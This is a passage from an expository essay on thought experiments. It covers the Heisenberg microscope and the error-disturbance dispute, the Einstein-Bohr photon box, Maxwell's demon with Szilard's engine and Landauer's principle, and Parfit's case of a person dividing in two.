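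The experiments measured spin and polarization, not position and momentum. A spin or polarization component has only two values, so no measurement can disturb it by more than a fixed amount, and a small enough error will always bring the product of error and disturbance below the limit. Disturbance to position or momentum has no such maximum, so the experiments support Ozawa's general relation more than they count against the microscope.

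In 2013 Paul Busch, Pekka Lahti and Reinhard Werner defended Heisenberg's relation by defining error and disturbance differently. As Conlon and colleagues explain, these definitions rate the measuring device regardless of the state it measures. The error is the largest deviation, over all the states used to calibrate the device, between its results and those of an ideal position measurement. The disturbance is defined in the same way, using a later momentum measurement. Busch, Lahti and Werner proved that the product of this position error and momentum disturbance is at least ħ/2. They also objected that Ozawa compares a quantity before the measurement with another after it, although quantum mechanics does not always allow the two to have values together.

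Physics World's *Uncertainty reigns over Heisenberg's measurement analogy* collected reactions. Aephraim Steinberg, a member of the Toronto group, thought that Busch and his colleagues had described a device's "disturbing power", while Ozawa's relation described the disturbance to a particular state. He found both questions interesting. Ozawa was more critical and compared the rival approach to looking at the Moon through a microscope instead of a telescope.

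Ozawa's example with the probe shows how both sides can be right. Whatever momentum the particle had, it leaves with the probe's momentum reversed. If its momentum was already close to that value, the disturbance is small, but across all possible particles the disturbance has no upper limit. Ozawa (2013), in *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation*, argued that this example refutes Busch, Lahti and Werner, because the error and disturbance, as they define them, are zero and infinite, so the product has no definite value. That objection seems weak, since their point was that a small error requires a large disturbance. Ozawa's other objection is stronger, because for nearly all devices of this simple type their error and disturbance are both infinite, which makes the relation useless to an experimenter.

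Ozawa's definition of disturbance also has a problem. Conlon and colleagues describe a proposal by Korzekwa, Jennings and Rudolph that the disturbance to B should count as zero if an exact measurement of A leaves the statistics of B unchanged. For the Toronto photons as prepared, X is equally likely to be +1 or −1 both before and after an exact measurement of Z, but Ozawa's definition gives a disturbance of √2. Ozawa later revised the definitions.

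Work on both lines continued in 2025 and 2026. *Tight qubit uncertainty relations studied through weak values in neutron interferometry* (2025) describes another neutron experiment, which confirmed a tight form of Ozawa's relation. Conlon and colleagues object to the word "violation" because Heisenberg never stated a precise inequality. Kosugi's *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements* (2026) proposes that the error should refer to the electron's position after the measurement. On this definition, Ozawa's example no longer breaks the limit. The probe shows exactly where the particle was, but the interaction has moved the particle by an uncertain amount, so we don't know exactly where it is now.

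Kosugi and Ozawa largely agree that Heisenberg thought the error of a measurement determines how uncertain the position is afterwards. Ozawa treats this as an obsolete assumption, while Kosugi treats it as part of what Heisenberg meant by error. Kosugi's general proof still lacks one step, which is to appear in a later paper.

We can't use the microscope to decide which definition to use. In Heisenberg's story, the electron is in the same place just before and just after the photon hits it, so an error about where it was is the same as an error about where it is. A reader who generalizes from this case will miss the distinction that the later dispute depends on.

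### How position and momentum kept a meaning

Van Dyck thinks that critics have misunderstood the purpose of the microscope. A fully quantum treatment would have been more consistent, but it would have taught Heisenberg's readers nothing about the concepts, because they didn't yet know what "position" and "momentum" meant in the new theory. Heisenberg instead started from the ordinary concepts and two facts that physicists accepted on independent grounds: lenses have limited resolving power, and electrons recoil when light hits them. These facts imply that such an experiment can't measure both quantities precisely. Physicists can therefore keep using both words for electrons, defining each by the experiments that measure that quantity, without supposing that an electron has exact values of both at once. Van Dyck takes from Kuhn the idea that a thought experiment can revise concepts in this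 way.

Heisenberg then showed that the new theory allows for the same imprecision. He derived from its mathematics a limit on the combined spread of position and momentum, which was of the same order of magnitude as the h from the microscope. Van Dyck regards this agreement as modest evidence for the theory, since a microscope that could measure more precisely than the limit allows would have been a serious problem for it. This argument doesn't require an exact match, and h is in fact about twelve times the theory's limit of ħ/2.

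This is a good defence of the microscope as a how-possibly explanation for why the old concepts survive in the new theory, but it doesn't establish Heisenberg's stronger claim that we cannot ascribe an exact position and momentum to an electron. The thought experiment shows only that we need not do so, and to reach his conclusion Heisenberg added a philosophical premise, operationalism, which holds that a concept has meaning only as far as experiments can measure it. Someone who rejects this premise can accept every step of the derivation and still believe that electrons have exact positions, as they do in David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics.

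Van Dyck also concedes that the photon's kick explains the limit on the microscope but not Kennard's theorem. Physicists can keep that distinction in mind and still find the story useful. *Minimum spacetime length and the thermodynamics of spacetime* (2025) begins with the microscope and adds gravity to explore whether there is a shortest possible length. It also warns that the uncertainty relation goes much deeper than this setup, because the particle has no well-defined position or momentum.

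### Weighing a photon

Quantum mechanics has a similar relation for energy and time, ΔE Δt ≳ ħ, where ≳ means "at least roughly". At the 1930 Solvay conference in Brussels, Einstein described a way around it. A box with perfectly reflecting walls contains light and a clock. At a set time, the clock opens a shutter so briefly that a single photon escapes, which fixes the time of escape as precisely as we like. We weigh the box before and after, taking as long as we need, so it seems we can measure the lost mass m as accurately as we like. That mass gives the photon's energy through E = mc², where c is the speed of light.

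Bohr had no answer at first. After a sleepless night he produced one, which runs roughly like this:

1. The box hangs from a spring, and we weigh it by reading its height on a scale to within Δq.
2. By the uncertainty relation for position and momentum, the box's vertical momentum is then uncertain by about Δp = ħ/Δq.
3. The weighing takes a time T. To detect a difference in mass Δm, the push that gravity gives to Δm during that time, which is TgΔm, must be larger than Δp. (Here g is the acceleration due to gravity.)
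4. In general relativity, a clock's rate depends on its height. An uncertainty Δq in height makes the clock's reading uncertain by ΔT = TgΔq/c².
5. Steps 2 and 3 give Δq > ħ/(TgΔm). Putting this into step 4 gives ΔT > ħ/(Δm c²).
6. Since Δm c² is the uncertainty in energy, ΔE ΔT > ħ.

Many books have repeated the appealing story that Einstein was defeated by his own theory of gravity. De la Torre, Daleo and García-Mata (2008), in *The Photon-Box Bohr-Einstein Debate Demythologized*, argue that both men were wrong. They say Einstein mistakenly imagined a photon with both a sharp energy and a sharp time of escape. Even in classical physics, a very short pulse of light is a mixture of many frequencies, and a photon's energy is h times its frequency. They conclude that the photon Einstein imagined does not exist. Einstein could reply that they are assuming what he wanted to question, since the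 weighing seems to show that the photon has a definite energy whatever the pulse looks like.

Their main objection to Bohr is that Einstein needed the moment when the photon escaped, while Bohr calculated an uncertainty that builds up in the clock during the weighing, which could happen long afterwards. They also reject Bohr's claim that the inequality in step 3 is obvious, and they describe quantum states of a box on a spring that violate it. That counterexample works only if Δm is a spread in the quantum state of the box. Bohr described Δm as the accuracy of the weighing, so he might not have accepted the counterexample, but he would still have needed to answer the objection about time.

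*Einstein's photon box revisited* (Schmidt, 2021) changes the weighing procedure. When the photon escapes, the box becomes slightly lighter and starts to bob on its spring around a higher rest position. We measure its height just before the escape and again a quarter of a swing later, at a moment set by the clock in the box. The difference between the two heights gives the lost mass. A signal from the box marks the second measurement, and an experimenter outside counts back from it to find when the photon escaped.

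Suppose that at the moment of escape the box's height is uncertain by δz and its momentum by δp. A quarter of a swing later, the initial momentum has turned into a displacement, which makes the energy uncertain by δE = c²ωδp/g, where ω is 2π divided by the time of a full swing. The clock's height was uncertain during that quarter swing, so its rate was too, which makes the time of escape uncertain by about δt = gδz/(c²ω). The product of δE and δt is δz δp, which is at least about h by the uncertainty relation for position and momentum.

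Schmidt also shows that Bohr could have left gravity out of the reply. A shutter is a moving object, so its position and momentum are uncertain. The more precisely it fixes the moment of opening, the less certain its energy is, and nobody can then know the energy of the whole box precisely enough beforehand. This is a robustness test, in which we change or remove a doubtful detail to see whether the target claim still follows. Bohr's conclusion passes despite a gap in his original argument. The test supports only a claim of consistency, because every version assumes that the box or the shutter obeys the uncertainty relation for position and momentum. Bohr was entitled to assume that, since Einstein's argument had not challenged it.

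### From the box to entanglement

Einstein may not have been attacking the uncertainty relation with his photon box. *Complementarity in the Bohr-Einstein Photon Box* (Dieks and Lam, 2007) quotes a letter that the physicist Paul Ehrenfest sent to Bohr in July 1931, after visiting Einstein. According to Ehrenfest, Einstein had long ago stopped doubting the uncertainty relations and had invented the box "for a totally different purpose". He was interested in the choice that remains after the photon has left. We can either weigh the box and predict the photon's energy, or open it, read the clock and predict when the photon will arrive at a given place. By then the photon may be light-years away, and it is hard to see how our choice could affect it.

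Dieks and Lam also calculate why we can't do both. The box's momentum and the clock's reading can both be sharp at the end of the experiment. But we want to know about the moment of escape, so we have to calculate backwards, and the further back we go, the less compatible the two quantities become. At a time t before the final measurement, their product changes by ħgt/c² when we swap the order of multiplication. By Robertson's theorem, this gives ΔE ΔT ≥ ħ/2. Dieks and Lam's calculation supports Bohr's conclusion and most of his reasoning.

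Nikolić (2012), in *EPR before EPR*, disagrees and thinks neither Einstein nor Bohr understood the case in 1930. The total energy is fixed, so if the photon has more, the box has less, but before the weighing neither has a definite energy of its own. In modern terms, the box and the photon are entangled, meaning a single quantum state describes the pair. Weighing the box gives the photon a definite energy and makes its timing indefinite, so the uncertainty relation holds without any appeal to gravity. Nikolić says both men missed this because it seemed absurd that handling a box could affect a distant photon. If Ehrenfest's letter is accurate, that is unfair to Einstein, who had seen the consequence and refused to accept it.

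In 1935 Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen replaced the box with a second particle, and energy and time with momentum and position. They argued that since a measurement on one particle can't affect the other, the distant particle must have had a definite position and a definite momentum all along, so quantum mechanics must be incomplete. In 1964 John Bell showed that theories in which distant particles carry their own values make different predictions from quantum mechanics, and in 1972 Stuart Freedman and John Clauser measured pairs of photons and got the results quantum mechanics predicted. The box failed to break the uncertainty relation, but it led Einstein to a question about distant objects that physicists could eventually settle by experiment.

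## Maxwell's demon and Szilard's one-molecule engine

A cup of hot coffee cools to room temperature, and nobody has seen one reheat itself by drawing heat from the air. The second law of thermodynamics generalizes this observation using a quantity called entropy. When a body at temperature T (measured from absolute zero) takes in a little heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T. When it gives off that much heat, its entropy falls by Q/T. If 100 joules pass from coffee at 350 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, the coffee loses about 0.29 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 0.33, so the total rises. Under the second law, the total never falls. Therefore no engine running in a cycle can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. For example, a ship cannot power itself just by taking heat from the seawater around it.

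Ludwig Boltzmann connected entropy to molecules with the formula S = k ln W, where S is entropy, W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A gas has far more ways to fill a box than to crowd into one half of it, so molecules moving at random nearly always spread out. But if the box holds only ten molecules, all ten are in the left half about once in every thousand times someone looks.

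In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell described a way around the second law of thermodynamics in a letter to the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait (quoted at length in Kastner 2025, *Maxwell's Demon*). He imagined two vessels of gas, A and B, separated by a wall with a hole in it. A "very observant and neat-fingered being" watches the molecules and moves a weightless slide over the hole, letting slow molecules pass from A to B and fast ones from B to A. A gets hotter and B colder, although nobody has done any work.

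Maxwell wanted to show that the second law is only statistical, not to propose a machine. Callender, in *Who's Afraid of Maxwell's Demon*, explains that Maxwell's targets were Boltzmann and Rudolf Clausius, who hoped to derive the law from mechanics as a law without exceptions. It holds for us because we handle molecules in enormous numbers, or as Maxwell put it in the letter, "Only we can't, not being clever enough." William Thomson named the being a demon in 1874, though Maxwell would have preferred "valve".

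For that purpose it doesn't matter whether a demon could exist, because Maxwell also made the point without one. He imagined every molecule in a gas reversing its motion. The laws of mechanics allow the reversed motion just as they allow the original, and in it a gas that has spread out gathers together again, so its entropy falls.

### Smoluchowski's trapdoor

Tiny particles in water jitter because molecules strike them unevenly. Einstein explained this Brownian motion in 1905, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the explanation in 1908. When the collisions happen to lift a particle, heat from the water turns entirely into the work of raising it, briefly violating the second law on a very small scale. Physicists then had to ask whether a machine could accumulate these violations.

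In 1912 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski examined several devices that might replace the demon. The best known is a small trapdoor over the hole in Maxwell's wall, which opens in only one direction and is held shut by a weak spring. Molecules arriving from one side push the door open and pass through, while molecules from the other side press it shut. Gas should build up on one side of the wall, and the difference in pressure could drive an engine.

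The trapdoor fails because it is as warm as the gas. Norton (2015) explains in *Maxwell's Demon Does Not Compute* that a door a single molecule can knock open must be so light that its own thermal energy makes it flap at random, letting molecules pass in both directions. Cooling the door would steady it, but that requires a colder body to carry the heat away, and an ordinary engine can already run on that temperature difference. Smoluchowski found the same kind of failure in every mechanism he examined, though he had no general proof.

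After Smoluchowski's lecture in Münster, an audience member named Kaufmann asked what would happen if an intelligent creature worked the door. Smoluchowski conceded that an intelligence outside physics could break the second law, but he suspected that a real one would use up energy in the process. Two years later he was more confident, pointing out that senses and nerves always consume energy. His answer seems sufficient, because the parts of any creature that obeys physics jitter like everything else, and we can't use physics to work out what any other creature could do.

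### Szilard's engine

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, returned to the intelligent creature in 1929. He assumed that a non-living device could stand in for it, and he reduced the gas to a single molecule. In an ordinary gas, random changes in volume are minute. A gas of one molecule, on the other hand, is always in one half of its box or the other. Norton, in *The Worst Thought Experiment*, sets out a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

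1. A molecule bounces around in a chamber of volume V, which the surroundings keep at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle. The molecule is now on one side, in a volume of V/2. The entropy of such a gas varies as k ln V, so it has fallen by k ln 2, or about 0.69k, and the demon has done no work.
3. The demon finds out which side the molecule is on.
4. The demon connects the partition to a weight, so that the partition can act as a piston and raise the weight as it moves towards the empty side.
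5. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and pushes it to the end of the chamber. Each push costs the molecule some energy, which the surroundings replace as heat.
6. The demon removes the partition and starts again.

The work comes from the expansion. One molecule exerts an average pressure P = kT/V, so as the gas expands from V/2 to V the work is

W = ∫ P dV = kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The surroundings have supplied that much heat, so their entropy has fallen by k ln 2, and everything else has returned to its initial state. The demon could turn any amount of heat into work by repeating the cycle.

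Szilard argued that finding the molecule creates entropy. If the measurement in step 3 creates at least k ln 2 of entropy on average, the demon gains nothing. He got this figure mainly by assuming that the second law holds and calculating how much entropy the measurement must then create. He also described a particular measuring device, but later commentators have found that part of his paper hard to follow, and it had little influence. John von Neumann passed on the simpler argument in his 1932 textbook on quantum mechanics.

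The backwards calculation is circular as a defence of the second law. Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, paraphrase it as "If the Second Law holds, then the Second Law holds!" They turn this into a general dilemma for anyone who uses information to defeat the demon. If the demon is an ordinary thermal system, the second law already covers it, and information adds nothing. If it is not, the defence requires a new law linking information to entropy, and that law needs independent justification. Callender reports that Popper had earlier criticised physicists for defending an exceptionless version of the second law, which Brownian motion had refuted in 1905.

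On a more charitable reading, Szilard took the second law for granted and wanted to know where the missing entropy goes. That is a reasonable question, but the second law and his engine's cycle together imply only that at least k ln 2 of entropy must appear somewhere, but not where.

### From measuring to forgetting

Léon Brillouin tried to supply the missing detail in 1950. His demon finds a molecule by bouncing a photon off it. Warm surroundings are already full of radiation, so the photon must carry much more energy than kT to stand out. When that energy ends up as heat, it creates more entropy than the demon can remove by using what it has learned. This argument doesn't assume that the demon obeys the second law, but it covers only one way of detecting a molecule. Information also plays no part in the calculation, since, as Norton points out, the entropy comes from making a signal strong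 enough to rise above the thermal noise.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a memory gives off heat. According to what is now called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, which adds at least k ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied the principle to the demon in 1982. He argued that the demon could measure the molecule's position without creating any entropy, but would have to record "left" or "right" and then erase that record to complete the cycle.

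The memory could be a second one-molecule chamber, with the molecule on the left or right of a partition. To reset it to "left" without first checking where the molecule is, the demon removes the partition, lets the molecule move through the whole chamber, and then pushes it into the left half with a piston. The push takes at least kT ln 2 of work on average, and all of it becomes heat. This is at least as much work as the demon gained from the engine.

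In 1987 Bennett wrote in *Scientific American* that the real reason the demon fails "has been uncovered only recently", and that nearly all the earlier explanations had been flawed. No new experiment had prompted the change. Physicists had used Szilard's engine for decades to illustrate that measuring must create entropy, and now they used it to illustrate that measuring need not. Bennett did describe measuring devices that he thought created no entropy. In one, the molecule's pressure tips a delicately balanced keel, which shows which side the molecule is on. Earman and Norton's reply describes the same problem that the trapdoor has: a keel light enough for one molecule to tip would rock wildly from its own thermal motion, so nobody could read it.

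*Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* answers that Earman and Norton misunderstand how Bennett and Landauer resolve the puzzle. Kastner sides with the older view and argues that measurement does require energy. Under the uncertainty principle, locating a molecule spreads out its momentum, and Kastner takes this to be an objective change that requires energy. But the demon only has to know which half of the chamber the molecule is in. For an air molecule in a chamber one centimetre wide, the uncertainty principle then requires a spread in momentum of only about a billionth of the molecule's thermal momentum. It is hard to see how that could always require kT ln 2 of energy.

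### The 2012 test

A team including Antoine Bérut and Sergio Ciliberto, of the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon, tested Landauer's principle in 2012, using a microscopic bead in water as a one-bit memory. As *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains, a laser held the bead by switching rapidly between two spots. The bead moved too slowly to follow the switching, so the spots acted as two wells with a barrier between them. The barrier was high compared with kT, which kept the bead in its well. One well stood for 0 and the other for 1.

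The bead was equally likely to start in either well. The team lowered the barrier, pushed the bead towards one chosen well and raised the barrier again, using the same procedure wherever the bead had started. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded motion. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, report that the average heat approached kT ln 2 as the erasure became slower.

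The erasure in the first test did not always succeed. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the conditions of that test as "partial erasure", and the minimum is lower when erasure is incomplete. If the bead ends in the wrong well one time in ten, the minimum falls from 0.69kT to about 0.37kT. The 2014 experiment also used a particle in water, but created the two wells with a feedback system that tracked the particle and applied forces to it.

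Norton rejects the claim that the 2012 experiment confirmed the principle. The experiment did show that the average heat from the bead behaves as the principle predicts when erasure is slow. But it measured only the heat passing between the bead and the water, and left out the vastly greater energy used by the laser and the rest of the equipment. Norton's main objection to the whole tradition concerns that kind of energy use.

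### Norton's case against the engine

Norton, who regards thought experiments as arguments in picturesque form, calls Szilard's engine "the worst thought experiment I know in science." His most serious objection is that it treats thermal fluctuations inconsistently. The demon exploits a fluctuation by catching the molecule in one half of the chamber, but the partition, piston and weight must behave as if they had no fluctuations at all.

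The partition shows what goes wrong. Szilard's readers usually assume it is massless and frictionless, so that moving it requires no work. But anything that can slide freely at temperature T has an average kinetic energy of kT/2 in its direction of motion. Setting this equal to mv²/2 gives a typical speed of v = √(kT/m), which grows without limit as the mass m approaches zero. A nearly massless partition would therefore race back and forth, and the demon would have to stop this motion to lock it in place, which creates entropy.

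Norton extends this to every process at the scale of molecules. A fluctuation can always undo a step that has just finished. Suppose the step creates entropy ΔS. The probability of finding the system in its final state, compared with the probability of finding it back where it started, then satisfies

ΔS = k ln (P_final / P_initial)

To favour success by only 20 to 1, a step must create k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k. Physicists working on Szilard's and Landauer's principles were tracking just 0.69k, and a step that creates only that much has 2 to 1 odds of success. Norton also insists that each step must create its own entropy. The demon must insert the partition, find the molecule, attach the weight, let the gas expand and remove the partition. At odds of 20 to 1 for each step, these five steps create about 15k in total.

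Some of what Szilard left out is easier to defend. A partition that moves without dissipating energy satisfies Popper's rule about idealizations, because it is a concession to the demon. If the demon fails even with perfect equipment, it will certainly fail with jittery equipment. This defense works if the claim is that no demon can beat the second law, but not if the claim is that measurement, or erasure, is what stops the demon. The other steps seem to dissipate no energy only because of the idealization.

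Norton also complains that thinking about information doesn't help explain why other demons fail. Smoluchowski's trapdoor, for example, doesn't seem to gather or store information, so there is nothing to erase. Fluctuations readily explain its failure.

Norton thinks the emphasis on information also delayed a simpler refutation, which he published in 2013. Physicists can represent the complete state of a system, including the position and momentum of every particle, as a single point in an abstract space called phase space. A set of possible states fills a region of that space. Liouville's theorem, a standard result in mechanics, says that the region can change shape as the states evolve, but its volume stays the same. The possible states of a gas in equilibrium fill a far larger volume than those of a gas sorted into hot and cold parts. A demon that reliably sorted the gas and then returned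 to its own initial state would compress the larger volume into the smaller one, which Liouville's theorem rules out. Norton also gives a quantum version of the argument.

This argument is better than Szilard's, but it may be closer to Bennett's than Norton allows, because it requires the demon to return to its initial state. A demon that keeps its records could end up in many different states, and its share of the volume could grow while the gas's share shrinks. The problem arises when the demon tries to clear its records, the step that Bennett said must dissipate heat. Callender seems right that if an explanation based on information can be translated into mechanics, information may be a useful guide, but the mechanics provides the explanation.

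### Two liberties and Einstein's chest

Norton blames the engine's success partly on the way people read thought experiments. Readers allow the storyteller to idealize by leaving out distracting details, and to treat a single case as typical, so that it can stand in for a general result that would be tedious to prove. In return, they get something easy to picture.

Einstein made good use of both. He imagined a large chest far out in space with an observer inside. Some being pulls with a constant force on a rope attached to the lid, so the chest accelerates. When the observer lets go of an object, it falls to the floor, as it would in a gravitational field. The conclusion doesn't depend on what sort of being could pull the rope. Einstein then treated falling objects as typical of everything in the chest. Light bends as it crosses the chest, and clocks near the floor run slower than clocks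 near the lid, so he inferred that gravity also bends light and slows clocks.

Szilard's use of the first liberty was much riskier, because he was studying thermal fluctuations and his idealization removed most of them. He acknowledged that the piston would jitter, but suggested imagining it as heavy and fast-moving so that the jitter could be neglected. Norton replies that a heavy, fast-moving piston is far from equilibrium, whereas an engine that creates no entropy needs almost perfectly balanced forces.

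The second liberty misled readers through a coincidence. The engine lowers entropy by k ln 2, and the molecule has two possible positions. In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, a choice between two equally likely signals carries an amount of information that also involves ln 2. Readers naturally supposed the match revealed a general law about information and entropy, but Norton says the story was not based on any such general theory.

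But Einstein's step from falling objects to clocks and light was also a leap, as Norton admits. We trust it because general relativity and many measurements later supported it, though only in part. Reasoning from the chest alone gives about half the measured bending of starlight near the Sun. A reader with only the two stories would have struggled to tell which generalization was safe. Later evidence made the difference, so it matters whether anyone has since found better support for Landauer's principle.

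### The case for Landauer's principle

Replying to Earman and Norton in 2003, Bennett accepted that Landauer's principle follows from applying the second law to memory. But he said that it "serves an important pedagogic purpose" by correcting the belief that every elementary step of information processing must dissipate about kT of energy, which had misled even von Neumann and Brillouin. Norton responds in *Too Good to be True* (2025) that the belief was right, because every step at this scale has to overcome fluctuations.

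James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman had published a more formal proof in 2007. They assumed a statistical version of the second law and also that a one-molecule gas can expand while creating essentially no entropy. Norton objected to the assumption about expansion.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, removes both assumptions. He derives the statistical second law from mechanics and probability, and he works throughout with averages. Szilard had compared nature to a casino in 1925: a gambler may win now and then, but no system guarantees a profit. In the same way, a single run may give off much less heat than the average, and this is no threat to a law about averages. Myrvold's theorem covers any procedure that takes two distinguishable memory states to the same final state. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the average entropy costs of starting from each state, then

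e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1

If erasing "left" and erasing "right" produce equal amounts of entropy, each must produce at least k ln 2. The amounts can also differ. A procedure could produce only about 0.1k when erasing "left", but it would then produce at least about 2.3k when erasing "right".

Myrvold also answers the complaint about pistons with a setup that has no piston. He puts a charged particle in a box and uses an electric field to push it gradually towards one end. If the field changes slowly enough, the average work put in while the field rises almost equals the average work recovered while it falls. This holds however much the particle and the field fluctuate.

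Readers could easily have taken Myrvold's result as a refutation of Norton's, so the two wrote a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (Myrvold and Norton 2023), explaining that their results are compatible. Myrvold counts only the entropy created in the memory and the heat baths around it. Norton also counts the entropy that the system changing the field must create to move reliably in one direction.

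Norton's total is the relevant figure for an engineer who wants to know the least entropy that a real molecular device could create. But Landauer's minimum can be correct for erasure even when other parts of the process create more entropy. It also seems possible for one slowly changing field to act on a great many memories at once, so that they share the entropy created outside them. If so, the outside entropy per bit might be small, and Landauer's minimum would matter again.

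In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) has since derived the same number with his own argument. He considers erasure in which a single procedure works for both starting states and leaves the surroundings in the same condition either way, so that no trace of the old record remains. Suppose that each starting state fills a volume V of phase space. By Liouville's theorem, the two volumes can't overlap or shrink, so the final state must have a volume of at least 2V. Its entropy is therefore higher than that of either starting state by at least k ln 2V − k ln V = k ln 2. Norton still thinks that suppressing fluctuations creates much more entropy, and that information has nothing to do with the result.

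They still disagree about memories whose contents we can partly guess. If a bit is "left" nine times out of ten, the usual formula, −k(p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)), implies that erasing it raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least 0.33k or so on average, which matches the unequal split that Myrvold's theorem allows. Norton says the minimum is still 0.69k, because the procedure has to work whichever state turns up. He argues that the formula mixes two kinds of probability. A free molecule moves between the two halves of its chamber, but a molecule in a working memory stays in one half, so "nine times out of ten" describes only what we know. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017) reports an experimental result that, as the title indicates, agrees with the usual formula. That seems to count against Norton on this point, though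 not on the entropy created by suppressing fluctuations.

### Can later success vindicate the engine?

Landauer's principle has led to much research. Experimenters have tested it with nanomagnets, single atoms and superconducting circuits. Theorists have moved on to erasure in a limited time, which requires more work than the ideal slow process. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) studies how that work depends on the duration for a memory with little friction. Norton's description of the field as a mix of relabelling and mistakes seems too harsh, since researchers have predicted amounts of heat and then measured them.

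None of this can vindicate Szilard's claim that measurement is what defeats the demon, because most researchers after Bennett have given that claim up. Landauer's principle is better supported, but by Myrvold's theorem and experiments on beads in water, neither of which depends on a massless partition. The heat measured in those experiments would be the same even if Szilard's engine were proved incoherent.

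Like Lucretius's spear, the engine deserves credit for raising a good question, which is whether handling information must generate heat. Norton would reply that Smoluchowski had already explained the demon's failure, and that the question misled people for most of a century. He includes himself, having criticized arguments about information for more than a decade before he noticed the argument from Liouville's theorem. Both assessments could be correct, because Smoluchowski had explained why demons fail but had not asked how much heat is generated by erasing a bit.

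## Impossible cases in philosophy

Physicists could test Landauer's principle in an experiment with beads in water, despite the flaws in Szilard's engine. Philosophers can seldom test their conclusions by experiment. Some of their best-known cases could never happen, so it is fair to ask why anyone should trust a judgement about them.

Part of the answer depends on why the case could not happen. A case is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature. The young Einstein imagined catching up with a beam of light, which is physically impossible because nothing with mass can travel that fast. A case is metaphysically impossible if it could not happen even under different laws of nature. The standard example is water that is not H₂O. Many philosophers hold that a liquid made of anything else would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same. A case is logically impossible if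 its description contradicts itself, as with a number that is both even and not even.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) also set apart cases that are "merely technically impossible", which break no law of nature but which people may never be able to carry out. He thought that how much an impossibility matters depends on the question. Imagining travelling beside a beam of light helped Einstein think about physics, but imagining a ship that outruns light would not help anyone estimate how soon astronauts could reach the nearest star.

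### The stone too heavy to lift

The old puzzle about an omnipotent being and a stone runs like this:

1. An omnipotent being can do anything.
2. Either it can make a stone that it cannot lift, or it can't.
3. If it can't make the stone, there is something it cannot do.
4. If it can make the stone, there could be something it cannot do, which is to lift it.
5. So no being is omnipotent.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A being that could make the stone but hasn't can still lift every stone there is, and would lose its omnipotence only by making the one it couldn't lift. There is a contradiction only if we also assume that an omnipotent being could never lose its power, an assumption religious believers have usually accepted.

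Thomas Aquinas held that omnipotence covers only what can be described without contradiction. "A stone too heavy for a being that can lift every stone" contradicts itself, so failing to make one is no weakness. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1964 that if God can do even contradictory things, he can both make the stone and lift it.

Aquinas's answer implies that a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift is logically impossible. Thinking about the stone is still useful because it shows that "can do anything" needs a limit. We only have to ask whether several assumptions are consistent, without believing in the stone or guessing how it would behave. It is harder to see how we could learn what to care about from an impossible case, as Parfit wanted to do.

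### Parfit's division

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses the philosopher David Wiggins's case of a man who divides like an amoeba. Parfit's fuller account, *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, starts from real patients. Surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy, and in some tests each half then seemed to have its own thoughts. One patient held a pipe out of sight in the left hand and tried to write its name with that hand. The writing began slowly with P and I, then sped up and became "PENCIL", apparently because the left half of the brain had guessed the word. The hand then crossed out the wrong letters and drew a pipe.

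Parfit next imagines that he is one of identical triplets. His body is dying, and both his brothers have fatal brain injuries. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body, Parfit would survive, as people survive a heart transplant.
2. People have survived with only half a working brain. So Parfit would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
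3. Now suppose they move both halves, one into each brother. Two people wake up. Each has Parfit's character, seems to remember his life and believes that he is Parfit.
4. They are two different people, so they can't both be the one person Parfit was.
5. The halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make Parfit one of these people rather than the other.
6. So he is neither of them.
7. But his relation to each is the same as it would have been if surgeons had destroyed the other half, and in that case he would have survived.
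8. So dividing is about as good as surviving, although nobody afterwards is Parfit. Identity, in the sense of being one and the same person, is not what matters.

Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares dreading division to regarding a drug that doubles the length of life as deadly. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side. *The Unimportance of Identity* adds a comparison with a community where every child has a twin and a child without siblings would suffer psychological harm. If some parents there have triplets, they needn't worry that their children have no twin, because what matters is having at least one sibling. Similarly, Parfit thinks what matters is that at least one future person will continue our memories, intentions and character.

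Parfit concedes that the operation will probably never be possible, because surgeons would also have to divide the lower brain without damaging it. He calls this impossibility merely technical, because the only part that might have been deeply impossible was the division of consciousness, which he says has already happened. Later evidence makes that less certain. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients with divided brains could indicate with either hand whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, although they couldn't compare objects on the two sides. Pinto's team took this to mean that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not.

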